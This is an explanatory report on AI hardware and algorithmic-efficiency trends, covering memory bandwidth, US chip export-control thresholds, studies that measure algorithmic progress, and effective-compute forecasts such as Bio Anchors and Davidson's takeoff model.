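Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters for each token, which makes them much faster for a single user. Suppose a model has 400 billion parameters, stored in 8 bits each, and uses 40 billion per token. The chips read 40 GB per token instead of 400 GB, so the maximum speed is ten times as high, although their memory must still hold the whole model. Batching helps less than it does for a model that uses every parameter for every token, because different users' tokens need different parameters. With 100 users, the chips read nearly all 400 GB at each step, but only about ten users' tokens use each parameter.

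Long conversations bring the memory limit back. To avoid reprocessing earlier tokens, the model keeps intermediate results for each one in a *key–value cache*, which the chip reads whenever it generates a new token. In a model built like the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, with 8-bit storage, the cache takes about 0.16 megabytes per token. A 100,000-token conversation therefore needs about 16 GB, and users can't share a cache.

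A Rubin chip has 288 GB of memory, which leaves room for about 13 such conversations after loading the 70 GB model. Its arithmetic units could serve almost 400 users if memory allowed. Each of the 13 users would get at most about 78 tokens per second, compared with 314 for a lone user with a short conversation. The shift towards reasoning models has therefore made memory more important, as well as increasing demand for inference compute.

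During training, the model processes many tokens together, so the chip performs many calculations with each parameter it reads. IFP therefore treats FLOP/s as the more relevant figure for training and memory bandwidth as the more relevant one for inference. Reasoning training falls somewhere between them, because the model has to generate attempts at each problem before it can learn from them.

### The memory wall

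Wulf and McKee coined the phrase "memory wall" in 1995. They had noticed that processors and memory were both improving exponentially but that processors were doing so faster, which meant that the gap would also grow exponentially. Gholami and colleagues checked the prediction against about 20 years of server hardware:

| | Growth every two years | Growth over 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Peak arithmetic speed | 3.0× | 60,000× |
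| Memory bandwidth | 1.6× | 100× |
| Interconnect bandwidth (between chips) | 1.4× | 30× |

On these figures, extrapolating peak FLOP/s will badly overestimate progress on any job that depends on moving data. *Co-Fabric* (2026), a proposal for connecting chips, still describes memory bandwidth as improving far more slowly than arithmetic speed.

The newest chips complicate this. The last column of the next table shows where each chip's two roofline limits are equal. It uses dense 8-bit figures for the Hopper and Blackwell chips and Nvidia's listed training figure for Rubin.

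| Chip | Year | Peak 8-bit speed (10^15 FLOP/s) | Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) | Operations per byte where the limits meet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 2022 | 2.0 | 3.35 | 591 |
| H200 | 2024 | 2.0 | 4.8 | 412 |
| GB300 (Blackwell) | 2025 | 5.0 | 8.0 | 625 |
| Rubin | 2026 | 17.5 | 22 | 795 |

From the H100 to Rubin, peak 8-bit speed grew 8.8-fold, close to the 9-fold that its long-run rate would have given over four years. Memory bandwidth grew 6.6-fold, far more than the 2.6-fold expected from its long-run rate. It even outgrew peak 16-bit speed, which only quadrupled. The memory wall remains, but the gap between 8-bit speed and bandwidth widened slowly over these four years, so applying the 20-year trend to current chips will exaggerate the gap.

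Four Nvidia chips are a small sample, and all of them were top products. In *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Epoch AI finds that memory bandwidth grew by only about 13% a year between 2017 and 2025 for chips from outside China, and by 24% a year for Chinese chips. From the H100 to Rubin, bandwidth grew by about 60% a year. The growth rate depends heavily on the choice of chips, so a forecaster who uses a bandwidth trend should say which chips it describes.

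The links between chips are slower still. A Rubin chip can exchange 3.6 terabytes per second with its neighbours, about a sixth of the rate at which it can read its own memory. Because of these links and the work of coordinating chips, a cluster's output rarely grows in proportion to its number of chips. *AI+HW 2035* (2026), a research roadmap, predicts that communication and coordination between chips will become the dominant problem as models spread over more of them.

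### Clusters, power and memory supply

Companies also get more compute by connecting more chips. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) compiled data on more than 500 AI supercomputers from 2019 to 2025, covering an estimated 10–20% of the world's capacity. The performance of the leading systems doubled every nine months. Each year they had 1.6 times as many chips, and each chip was 1.6 times as fast, so performance grew about 2.6 times a year. Training compute has grown faster than that, partly because companies have also lengthened their training runs.

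In 2019 a system with more than 10,000 chips was rare. Colossus, xAI's supercomputer, had 200,000. According to IFP, by June 2025 it had 150,000 H100s, 50,000 H200s and 30,000 GB200s, and over 70% of its 8-bit speed still came from the H100s and H200s, which belong to the older Hopper generation. A new generation of chips takes a while to change what companies can train, so a chip's launch date is a poor date to use in a forecast.

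The largest of these systems use as much electricity as a medium-sized city. If the number of chips grows 1.6-fold a year and each chip draws the same power, electricity demand doubles about every 18 months. Newer chips have tended to draw more power than older ones. A company can order chips much faster than a utility can build power stations and transmission lines.

Nvidia's reference design for a 100-megawatt site has 40,000 Rubin chips, or 2.5 kilowatts per chip including supporting equipment. Ten such sites, using a gigawatt in total, could perform about 5 × 10^27 FLOP in 90 days with 16-bit arithmetic at 40% utilisation, roughly ten times the compute used to train Grok 4. With 8-bit arithmetic, the figure is 2.2 × 10^28. A forecaster who uses power as a gate for later training runs therefore has to choose a number format first, since it changes the estimate more than fourfold.

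Better chips also ease the power limit. Epoch AI cites Nvidia's claim that Rubin delivers 5.4 times Blackwell's performance per megawatt. That figure may depend on the number format and favourable workloads, but even half that gain would let a company with a fixed power supply expand its compute substantially.

Memory supply is a separate limit. AI chips use *high-bandwidth memory* (HBM), which manufacturers build in stacks beside the processor. The H100 has five stacks, the H200 six and Rubin eight, so a fixed supply of stacks equips fewer of the newer chips. IFP points out that Hopper and Blackwell chips draw on much of the same memory supply. Epoch AI considers HBM supply the binding constraint on near-term production at the Chinese company Huawei. Doubling a processor's peak speed would not by itself let Huawei build more chips.

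### Chip figures as gates in export rules

The United States has used chip specifications as decision gates since October 2022, when it restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. The first rule covered chips that exceeded limits on both processing performance and interconnect speed. Nvidia complied by selling chips with slower interconnects, such as the H800. In October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers the controls, dropped the interconnect limit.

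BIS kept a measure called *total processing performance* (TPP), which is peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number. According to Introl's *BIS Reverses Course*, the H200 performs 989.5 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 989.5 × 16 = 15,832. At 8 bits the chip is twice as fast, so its TPP is the same. This is a sensible correction for number formats, which marketing figures lack, but it doesn't account for memory.

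The 2023 rule's main controls covered any chip with a TPP of at least 4,800, according to Mondaq's *BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting China's Acquisition Of Semiconductor Equipment* (2023). They also covered chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 if their *performance density* (TPP divided by the area of the silicon) was at least 5.92. The density test was meant to stop buyers from combining many small chips to replace a large one. A second tier covered chips with a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2.

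Nvidia designed the H20 to fall just under these limits. It is a Hopper chip that does much less arithmetic per second than an H100 but has more memory. The first four rows below use specifications from Tom's Hardware, and the last two apply the calculations above to a 70 GB model.

| | H100 | H20 |
|---|---|---|
| Peak 8-bit speed (10^12 FLOP/s) | 1,980 | 296 |
| TPP | about 15,800 | about 2,370 |
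| Memory | 80 GB | 96 GB |
| Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) | 3.35 | 4.0 |
| Most tokens per second for one user | 48 | 57 |
| Users served together before arithmetic is the limit | about 300 | 37 |

The H20 has 15% of the H100's arithmetic speed, but a roofline estimate gives it a 19% higher maximum token rate for a single user. Analysts reported similar figures. SemiAnalysis' *Nvidia's New China AI Chips*, which appeared before the H20 entered mass production, put it more than 20% ahead of the H100 in language-model inference, and ChinaTalk's *Ban the H20* gives a 20% higher peak token rate. But in the roofline estimate, the H100 overtakes the H20 when about 44 users are batched together, and at 300 it is nearly seven times as fast.

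The H20 was a false fail for inference with small batches. BIS wanted to keep powerful AI computing out of China, but the H20 stayed below the gate even though it was better than the restricted chip at this important job. The gate worked much better for training. But by the time reasoning models had made inference more valuable, Chinese companies were ordering H20s in huge numbers. IFP's *The H20 Problem* counted more than 1.3 million in pending exports, worth over $16 billion.

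The government responded by restricting memory. In December 2024, BIS added controls on HBM itself, as Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024) reports. On 9 April 2025, it told Nvidia that the H20 needed a licence, about 18 months after announcing the limits the chip was built to meet. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia writes off $5.5 billion in GPUs* (2025), the requirement also covered any other chip matching the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge on unsold stock and purchase commitments.

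In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published a limit on memory bandwidth in a rule that relaxed its export controls. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for licences to export certain chips to China. A chip qualifies only if its total processing performance (TPP) is below 21,000 and its total memory bandwidth is below 6,500 GB per second. The H200 is well under both limits, while AMD's MI325X, with a TPP of 20,800, only just qualifies.

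The rule makes it hard for a company to design a new chip to fit the export limits, as Nvidia did with the H20 under earlier limits, because a chip must already have been on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule. An independent American laboratory must check the chip's arithmetic speed, memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth and memory capacity. Exports of a product to China may not exceed half of its American sales, measured in TPP.

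A US licence doesn't guarantee that any chips reach China. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter that ended in October 2026, then announced on 17 November, without giving a reason, that it had stopped shipping them, as The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* (2026) reports. China also restricts imports of the H200, and about 600,000 were in Hong Kong pending permission to enter the mainland, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026).

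Chinese companies can also rent chips in other countries. A rule in force since 19 November 2026 addresses this with a gate for data centres. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre providing more than 12 million TPP in total to companies with headquarters in China or certain other countries. Linked data centres count together, so operators can't avoid the gate by dividing the work between sites. Computing used only for commercial recommendation systems is exempt if someone files a report with BIS. Data centres that already served such companies above the limit had 90 days to get a licence.

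Twelve million TPP equals about 750 H100s or H200s. It equals about 86 Rubin chips, slightly more than one 72-chip rack, because each has a TPP of around 140,000 at the 8-bit speed. The new gate is based only on arithmetic, so an H100 and an H200 count equally even though the H200 has 43% more memory bandwidth. An operator that mainly wants to serve chatbots can get substantially more out of the same allowance by choosing the chip with better memory.

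## Measuring algorithmic efficiency

*Algorithmic efficiency* is how much performance a company gets from the FLOP that its money, chips and power allow it to use. Outsiders can't count ideas the way they can count chips, so researchers estimate progress from how much compute better methods save. Their estimates for language models range from about twofold to sixtyfold a year, partly because the data are poor and partly because studies use the same term for different quantities.

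### Compute-equivalent gain

If an old method needs compute C to reach some level of performance and a new method needs C/f, the new method's *compute-equivalent gain* is f. With a gain of 4, the new method needs a quarter of the compute. *Effective compute* is physical compute multiplied by the gain relative to the methods of a reference year, so 10^24 FLOP used with a method that has a gain of 4 counts as 4 × 10^24 FLOP.

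This is simple as long as f is the same at every budget, which it may not be. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, therefore treat the gain as a function, f(C). Scaling laws show why. Suppose the reducible part of the loss is a × C^(−p) for the old method and b × C^(−q) for the new one. Setting the old method's loss at C equal to the new method's loss at C/f gives

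f(C) = (a/b)^(1/q) × C^(1 − p/q).

If p and q are equal, the gain doesn't depend on C, so a student with one chip gets the same gain as OpenAI. If q is larger than p, the new method improves faster with scale and the gain grows with the budget. For two real designs with measured values of p = 0.067 and q = 0.093, every tenfold increase in C nearly doubles the gain.

### Retraining image models

The most direct way to measure a gain in algorithmic efficiency is to train old and new models to the same score and compare the FLOP used. Hernandez and Brown (2020) did this for image recognition in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*. Their target was the accuracy of AlexNet, the 2012 model that started the modern wave of interest in neural networks. AlexNet's five best guesses included the right label 79.1% of the time on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

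Hernandez and Brown mostly used public re-implementations of later models and recorded how much compute each had used when it matched AlexNet's accuracy. By 2019, EfficientNet-b0 needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet, because it made 22 times fewer passes through the training images and did half as much arithmetic per pass. Efficiency had doubled every 16 months. Moore's law, the historical trend in chips, would have given an 11-fold improvement over the same period.

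Small choices affect the measured gain even in a clean comparison like this. AlexNet nearly reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes, and if training had stopped there, the gain would have been 30-fold instead of 44-fold. Hernandez and Brown also smoothed the schedule that controls how quickly training adjusts a model's parameters. This often raised the measured efficiency two- to fourfold, with no meaningful effect on final accuracy.

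Estimates of algorithmic progress can depend heavily on the accuracy target. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) estimates how long it takes for the compute needed to reach a given ImageNet accuracy to halve. The halving time is 7.7 months for 60% accuracy on the first guess, 5.4 months for 84% and 0.67 months for 88%. The last figure implies that the compute needed falls roughly 250,000-fold a year, which is not credible. Top models had only just reached 88%, so there was very little history from which to estimate a trend.

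The method also can't measure the gain when a system first achieves an ability. No system before AlexNet had reached its accuracy, so there was no earlier compute figure to compare with AlexNet's. Hernandez and Brown argue that such firsts might represent a hundredfold gain or more, so they consider their 44-fold figure an underestimate of progress in image recognition. They also found faster gains elsewhere, such as in machine translation, where the compute needed for a fixed score fell 61-fold in three years.

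### Fitting a trend to old language models

Retraining hundreds of language models would cost a fortune. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, instead collected published results for about 231 models from 2012 to 2023, all tested on the same few collections of text. They fitted a scaling law with an extra ingredient:

L = E + A / (N × g_N)^α + B / (D × g_D)^β

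Here L is the loss, N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of training text, and E, A, B, α and β are constants. The new terms, g_N and g_D, grow exponentially with a model's publication date, so a parameter in a 2020 model counts for more than a parameter in a 2015 model. Since training compute is about 6 × N × D, multiplying the two growth factors gives the growth in effective compute from better methods.

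The compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every 8 months, which compounds to a gain of about 20,000-fold over a decade. Gundlach and colleagues put the total gain from 2012 to 2023 at about 22,000-fold. The 95% range for the halving time was about 5 to 14 months, so the ten-year gain could be anywhere from 380-fold to 17-million-fold.

Ho and colleagues tried around 90 versions of their formula. Some let the scaling exponents change, which would make the gain from better methods depend on scale, and these fitted the historical data almost as well as the version they chose. They therefore could not really tell from the data whether better methods had helped everyone equally or had mostly helped those with large budgets.

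Whitfill (2025) raises a different problem in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*. The formula assumes that everyone publishing in a given year has equally good methods, but some companies are ahead, and they choose how much compute and data to use knowing how good their methods are. If companies with better methods also use more data, the formula attributes part of the methods' effect to the data, and the estimate of algorithmic progress is too low. If better methods lead companies to use less data, the estimate is too high.

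In one of Whitfill's simulations, true progress was 45% a year. The estimate was 16.5% when the correlation between data and quality of method was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5. He doesn't claim to know which case is real, but he offers some evidence from β, which describes how much additional data helps. β was about 0.37 in controlled experiments but about 0.04 in the historical fit. Taken at face value, this difference means the fit overstated the rate of progress about ninefold.

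Slowing the rate ninefold would lengthen the halving time to more than six years and cut the gain over a decade from 20,000-fold to about threefold. Experiments with tiny models have since found a larger gain than that, so the full correction is probably too large, and Whitfill himself calls it a first pass. The criticism is still serious. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, written by someone who also worked on the 2024 study, calls it "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

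### Taking a modern model apart

Whitfill recommends experiments in which researchers control the methods and the compute. Gundlach and colleagues ran such experiments on a small *Transformer*, the kind of neural network, introduced in 2017, behind nearly all of today's language models. They replaced one modern component at a time with an older one, retrained the model, and measured how much more compute it needed, a method called *ablation*.

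Most of the gains were modest. A newer way of representing word order cut the compute needed by a factor of 1.44. A newer activation function, the simple formula that a network applies to its intermediate results, cut it by a factor of 1.17, and replacing an older rule for adjusting parameters with a modern one cut it by a factor of 1.67. Changes to the learning-rate schedule made less than 5% difference.

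Multiplying the individual gains, including the gain from replacing the older LSTM with the Transformer, predicts a 21.7-fold total gain. (An LSTM, or long short-term memory network, reads text one token at a time and carries a running memory forward.) When the researchers compared a modern Transformer directly with an LSTM, the gain was only 7.9-fold. For four of the changes made since 2017, multiplying the individual gains predicts a 3.55-fold combined gain, but the measured gain was 1.33-fold.

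This is probably because designers choose components to work together. An old part is mismatched with the rest of a modern model, so it hurts performance more there than it did in its original design. Multiplying the gains claimed in separate papers therefore tends to overestimate total progress.

A 7.9-fold gain is far smaller than a 22,000-fold one. Published work suggests further gains by a factor of about 2 from mixture-of-experts designs, up to 3 from better data and about 1.6 from better tokenisation. Even with all of these, the total gain at small scale is less than 100-fold.

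### A gain that grows with scale

Gundlach and colleagues found most of the missing progress by training models of different sizes. Reducible loss fell as a power of compute, with an exponent of 0.093 for the Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. The Transformer's advantage therefore grew with scale. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a reducible loss of 3.4, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5. Transformers with and without the later improvements had nearly the same exponent, so those improvements helped about equally at every size tested.

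The second scale-dependent change was in how to divide compute between parameters and training text. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues advised companies to spend most of any extra compute on more parameters. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues showed that parameters and training text should grow together, advice that became known by the name of their model, Chinchilla. Following the older advice wastes little compute at moderate budgets and more at large ones.

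Extending the curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023, gives this breakdown:

| Change | Gain at 2023 budgets |
|---|---|
| From LSTMs to Transformers scaled on the 2020 advice | 352 |
| From the 2020 advice to the Chinchilla advice | 3.7 |
| All the scale-independent changes counted | 2.6 |
| Total | about 3,360 |

The first two changes make up 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale, which suits gains that multiply. The figure of 22,000 is 6.5 times the total, and better data, better tokenisation or many small innovations might explain the difference.

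The steeper slope was measured, but the 3,360 is extrapolated far beyond the measured range. The largest Transformer had 29 million parameters and took about 2 × 10^17 FLOP to train, by the usual rule of 6 FLOP per parameter per token, so the extrapolation covers a factor of more than 60,000 in compute. When Gundlach and colleagues made the gap between the two exponents 25% larger or smaller, the total ranged from 485 to about 36,000, even with the loss at 10^16 FLOP held at its measured value. LSTMs might also scale better if researchers tuned them as carefully as they have tuned Transformers.

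If the finding holds up, algorithmic progress has mostly benefited companies with a lot of compute. At 10^16 FLOP, Gundlach and colleagues suggest the gain might be only about 20, less than the 32-fold improvement that Moore's law would give chips over ten years. It would also mean that algorithms and compute are not separate sources of progress. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) illustrates this with two formulas, in which T is training compute and A is the quality of algorithms. The usual one is

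capability = A × T,

so better algorithms help however little compute there is. An extreme alternative is

capability = min(A, T) × T.

Under the second formula, better algorithms help only until A catches up with T, so capability would level off at T² if compute stopped growing. The paper says Gundlach and colleagues have proved "conclusively" that the first formula is wrong. That seems too strong for experiments this small, but the first formula now needs a defence, which it didn't seem to need before.

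In Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, a University of Chicago team reviewed past algorithmic advances and ran small tests. They report that the most important advances took large amounts of compute to develop and validate. Small experiments can therefore miss a breakthrough, because a method that looks only slightly better at small scale may be much better at large scale.

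Scale dependence can't explain all recent progress, though. *The least understood driver of AI progress* notes that capabilities improved over the past year without much growth in training compute, and suggests that better data is the more likely explanation. Companies now filter their training text heavily, generate some of it with other models, and spend billions of dollars on data. The essay suggests that better data may account for most of what people call algorithmic progress, which would make the name misleading. The evidence is indirect, and Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on data that could test this.

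### Why the reference model matters

When an efficiency gain depends on scale, the measured rate of progress depends on the old method chosen for comparison. For example, a company might train the same modern Transformer design, with a mixture of experts, every year on a budget that grows about fourfold a year, without inventing anything. Its gain over an LSTM would rise by 63% a year, because the Transformer's advantage grows with the budget, but its gain over an ordinary Transformer would stay at about 2, so the rate of progress by that measure would be zero.

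Both figures are correct, but they measure different things. The first measures how much worse off the company would be if it still used LSTMs, which no leading company does. A forecaster who wants to know how much future discoveries will help needs a recent reference model, because a trend measured against a 2012 design may be of very little use for this. Any estimate is hard to use if its reference model isn't given.

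### Less compute or more ability

There are two ways to express progress even with a fixed reference. One can hold ability fixed and ask how much less compute it takes each year, or hold compute fixed and ask how much more able the models become. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimate both. They place models on a single ability scale built from many benchmarks and use the formula

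ability = k × ln(training compute) + b.

The slope k says how much ability extra compute buys. The remainder, b, measures the quality of the methods. To estimate k without mixing in algorithmic progress, they looked within three generations of Meta's Llama models, since models of the same generation share a training recipe. The average was 0.168. Among the best models, b rose by 0.297 a year. At fixed compute, then, ability rises by about 0.3 points a year, which is roughly the difference between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 on this scale. At fixed ability, the compute requirement falls each year by a factor of

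e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6.

The second figure is much less certain than the first. With only the Llama 2 models, b rises by 0.26 a year and the compute saving is about fourfold. With only Llama 3.1, b rises by 0.40 a year and the saving is about twentyfold. The rise in b is only about 50% larger for Llama 3.1, but the compute saving is five times as large because the rise is divided by k in the exponent. Across all three generations, the uncertainty range for the compute saving runs from a factor of 1 (no progress) to 50.

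The compute saving helps estimate when smaller companies will be able to match today's best model, and the rise in ability helps estimate how fast the best models would improve if a chip shortage froze everyone's budget. Converting one into the other with k requires assuming that better methods help equally at every scale. Ho and colleagues make that assumption in the 2025 study because they have too little data to test it.

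### Catching up and moving the frontier

*Catch-up progress* is the reduction in compute needed to reach an ability that some model already has. *Frontier progress* is the contribution of better methods to reaching abilities that no model yet has. Catch-up progress can be much faster because later developers know the goal is achievable and can often copy the leader's method or train on its model's outputs.

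The highest estimate comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies AI risk. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) uses models from 2023 to 2025. For each level of ability, it draws a line through the models that reached that level with less compute than any before them. The median slope was a 16-fold reduction in compute per year, while an average using the author's own weights for the different levels was about 60-fold. The forecast for the following year was lower than that average, at about 20-fold, with an 80% range from 2 to 200.

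| Study | Compared models | Period | Fall in compute needed, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Image models at AlexNet's accuracy | 2012–2019 | 1.7× |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Transformers against LSTMs, extrapolated | 2012–2023 | 2.1× |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Language models, pre-training only | 2012–2023 | 2.7× (1.8 to 5.3) |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Best models on a combined ability scale | 2023–2025 | 6× (1 to 50) |
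| MIRI | Cheapest models yet at each level | 2023–2025 | 16× to 60× |

The estimates differ partly because the older studies of language models leave out post-training, including the reasoning training that raised scores so much after 2024. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, a co-author of the Rosetta Stone paper, agrees that threefold a year is too low an estimate for catch-up progress.

The difference in method explains more of the gap between the estimates of 6 and 16. As a check on their main result in the 2025 study, Ho and colleagues also drew lines through individual models, and got compute savings from 2-fold to 400-fold a year, with a median of about 10. On similar data, then, using MIRI's kind of analysis raises the estimate from 6 to about 10, roughly half of the way to 16 on a logarithmic scale. However, lines through only a few models can be very misleading. For example, GPT-5 came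 out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the compute. Naively extrapolating that one-month difference to a full year gives a saving of 5^12, or about 244 million-fold.

Picking the model with the least training compute at each level also biases the result, an example of the regressional form of Goodhart's law. Estimates of training compute can be wrong by a factor of three or more, and underestimating a model's compute makes it more likely to look like a new record. As more models appear, there are more chances for such an error, so the line falls too steeply.

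One commenter on the full post argued that 60-fold was an overestimate because newer models are more likely to have been tuned for benchmarks or trained on leaked questions. The commenter also objected to counting reasoning training as algorithmic progress. The author asked how that differed from counting the Transformer, but acknowledged one possible difference, that reasoning models may be using extra inference compute in place of training compute. MIRI's measure ignores inference compute, so part of the apparent saving may be compute moved from training to inference.

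*The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a personal best guess of about tenfold a year for gains in algorithmic efficiency, including post-training, with an 80% range from 2 to 50. It warns that this guess could easily change. The uncertainty greatly affects any gate based on training compute. Suppose an ability takes 10^26 FLOP today. After two years it would take about 10^25 if the saving is threefold a year, 10^24 if it is tenfold and less than 3 × 10^22 if it is sixtyfold. In the last case, many more organisations could afford it.

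### Falling prices

Prices look like a convenient way around all this, since companies publish them and buyers care about them. The trouble is that a price combines several things:

price = FLOP needed × cost per useful FLOP × markup.

Only the first is algorithmic efficiency as defined here. The second depends on chip prices, electricity and how much of the time the provider's chips are in use. The third depends on competition and strategy.

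Hernandez and Brown give the early example of DawnBench, a public contest to train an image model to a fixed accuracy as cheaply as possible. Within a year of the contest's announcement, the cost fell from $2,323 to $12.60, a factor of 184. The FLOP needed for the same accuracy fell only about tenfold, over about four years. Most of the drop in cost must therefore have come from cheaper cloud computing, newer chips and better use of them.

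The price of using a finished model is even harder to interpret. The price of answers at a fixed quality might fall tenfold in a year. If chips deliver 1.3 times as much computing per dollar, larger batches double the useful work per chip, and competition halves the ratio of price to cost, those changes together explain a factor of 5.2, leaving about 1.9 for better algorithms. An outsider sees only the tenfold fall, and a company selling below cost to win customers could produce the same price with no technical progress.

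Prices reflect some progress that FLOP counts miss. FlashAttention, a way of arranging a Transformer's calculations so that the chip moves less data, makes models faster without reducing the number of operations. Its compute-equivalent gain is therefore 1, meaning no improvement, even though it saves money. Price trends also depend on whether they are measured per token or per answer. Providers usually charge by the token, and a reasoning model may write forty times as many tokens to answer one question, so the price per token can fall tenfold while the price of an answer quadruples.

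## Forecasts that wait for a level of effective compute

Some forecasters expect AGI once training runs reach a certain size. Better algorithms get more out of the same chips, so these forecasters count chips and algorithms together as *effective compute*:

E = C × S

C is the physical compute of the largest training run, in FLOP, and S is the efficiency of its algorithms relative to a base year, often 2020. Suppose AGI requires R effective FLOP, the largest run so far used E₀, and effective compute grows by a factor of g each year. The wait in years is then

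log(R ÷ E₀) ÷ log(g).

Forecasters can estimate g from past spending, chip prices and algorithms. They have only indirect evidence for R, which is the gate, because nobody has trained an AGI.

### What the product assumes

Epoch AI explains the idea with a curve of capability against training compute. A better algorithm shifts the curve to the left, so a company can reach the same capability with less compute, or greater capability with the same compute. Multiplying C by S implies that making algorithms ten times more efficient raises capability as much as having ten times as many chips.

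This makes sense only if some amount of compute would have been enough for AGI even with the base year's algorithms. Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, explicitly assumes that experts in 2020 could have trained AGI given a vast amount of compute and two to five years to experiment with it. Nobody can test this assumption. If AGI needs a discovery that no amount of compute can replace, R is infinite and the formula gives no date.

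The product also assumes that an algorithmic improvement multiplies effective compute by the same factor at every scale. In experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, the Transformer's advantage over older designs grew with compute, which suggests that the factor depends on scale. If so, a company that buys more chips also raises its S, and a forecaster who projects compute and S separately will get the growth rate wrong.

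Even the split between C and S depends partly on how gains are counted. Utilisation tends to fall as clusters grow, and engineers work hard to keep it steady. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* points out that an outsider would see the same utilisation and a bigger training run, and would credit the whole gain to compute.

### Bio Anchors: a requirement taken from biology

In 2020 Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety work, asked its senior researcher Ajeya Cotra when human-level AI would arrive, as the blogger Scott Alexander recounts in *Biological Anchors*. Her report, usually called Bio Anchors, uses three steps to forecast when transformative AI will arrive.

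As a first step, Cotra estimated how much compute it would take to train a transformative model with 2020 algorithms, using several comparisons with biology, or "anchors". Ahuja and Schmidt, who re-examined one of them, count six. The most natural anchor is the amount of computation in a human brain, which Cotra used to estimate how much training a model of that size would need. The estimate depends heavily on the model's *horizon*, which is how long it must run for each example it learns from. Lengthening the horizon from ten seconds to a month raises the estimate by about five orders of magnitude.

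Another anchor is the total computation done by the nervous systems of all animals over evolutionary history, which is more than 10^40 FLOP. Nearly all of it was done by nematodes, which are tiny worms. Cotra used this anchor mainly as an upper bound. She then weighted the anchors and combined them into a single probability distribution for the compute required.

The second step projects how much compute a company could afford. Cotra expected the compute a dollar buys to double every 2.5 years. She expected spending on the largest training run to rise quickly to about $200 billion, then grow by only 3% a year. She also expected better algorithms to halve the compute requirement roughly every 2.5 years, which means S grows by a factor of about 1.3 a year.

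The third step is to estimate when affordable compute will reach the requirement. The requirement is a distribution, so the output is a probability for each year, with a median of 2053.

### Davidson's model and the effective FLOP gap

Bio Anchors has one gate and treats progress before it as steady. Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, asked what happens when AI can already do much of the work and helps to improve itself. He focuses mainly on *takeoff speed*, which he defines as the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could readily automate all of them.

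He weights tasks by their economic value in 2020. "Readily" means that automation would be profitable and that organisations could make the necessary changes within a year. Even automating 20% of tasks would be worth about $10 trillion a year, because about half of the $100 trillion world economy goes to labour.

Davidson puts the requirement for AGI at 10^36 effective FLOP, with 2020 as the base year. He puts the requirement for the 20% mark 10,000 times lower, at 10^32, and calls this distance the *effective FLOP gap*. His evidence for its size is loose:

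- GPT-3 took about 300 times as much compute to train as GPT-2. Davidson guesses that crossing the gap might take two improvements of that size, or about 90,000-fold.
- Among people, a 10% larger brain goes with about five more IQ points. Stretched a very long way, this gives about 120 points for a brain ten times as large. A model ten times as large might need 100 times as much training compute, so the gap would be about 100-fold.
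- If the easier tasks need only training with short horizons and the hardest need long ones, the gap would exceed 100,000-fold.

He settles on four orders of magnitude but considers anything from one to eight plausible. The model's code fills in the requirements for other levels of automation:

| Share of cognitive tasks AI can do | Effective FLOP required |
|---|---|
| 5% | 3.7 × 10^30 |
| 10% | 1.4 × 10^31 |
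| 20% | 1 × 10^32 |
| 50% | 5.2 × 10^33 |
| 100% | 1 × 10^36 |

To estimate how quickly effective compute crosses this gap, Davidson assumes that investors "wake up" when AI can readily automate about 6% of tasks. Companies then devote a rapidly growing share of the world's AI chips to the largest training run, and effective compute grows about fivefold a year. Once that share can't rise further, growth slows to about 2.5-fold a year. In his simplest calculation, the rising share of chips accounts for one of the four orders of magnitude, and the other three take about eight years.

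That calculation leaves out automation. When AI does a fraction x of the tasks in an economy, people can concentrate on the rest, which raises output by a factor of at least 1/(1 − x). AI can also do far more of the automated tasks than people did, which raises output further until the remaining human tasks limit it. Davidson's best guess for the upper limit is 1/(1 − x)³. Automating half of all tasks would therefore multiply output by 2 to 8.

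The same formula applies to research. More research effort produces better algorithms and chips. These raise effective compute, which lets AI do more research. Davidson estimates that each doubling of cumulative spending on software research has produced about 1.25 doublings of algorithmic efficiency, and that the same doubling for hardware research has produced about five doublings of computing per dollar.

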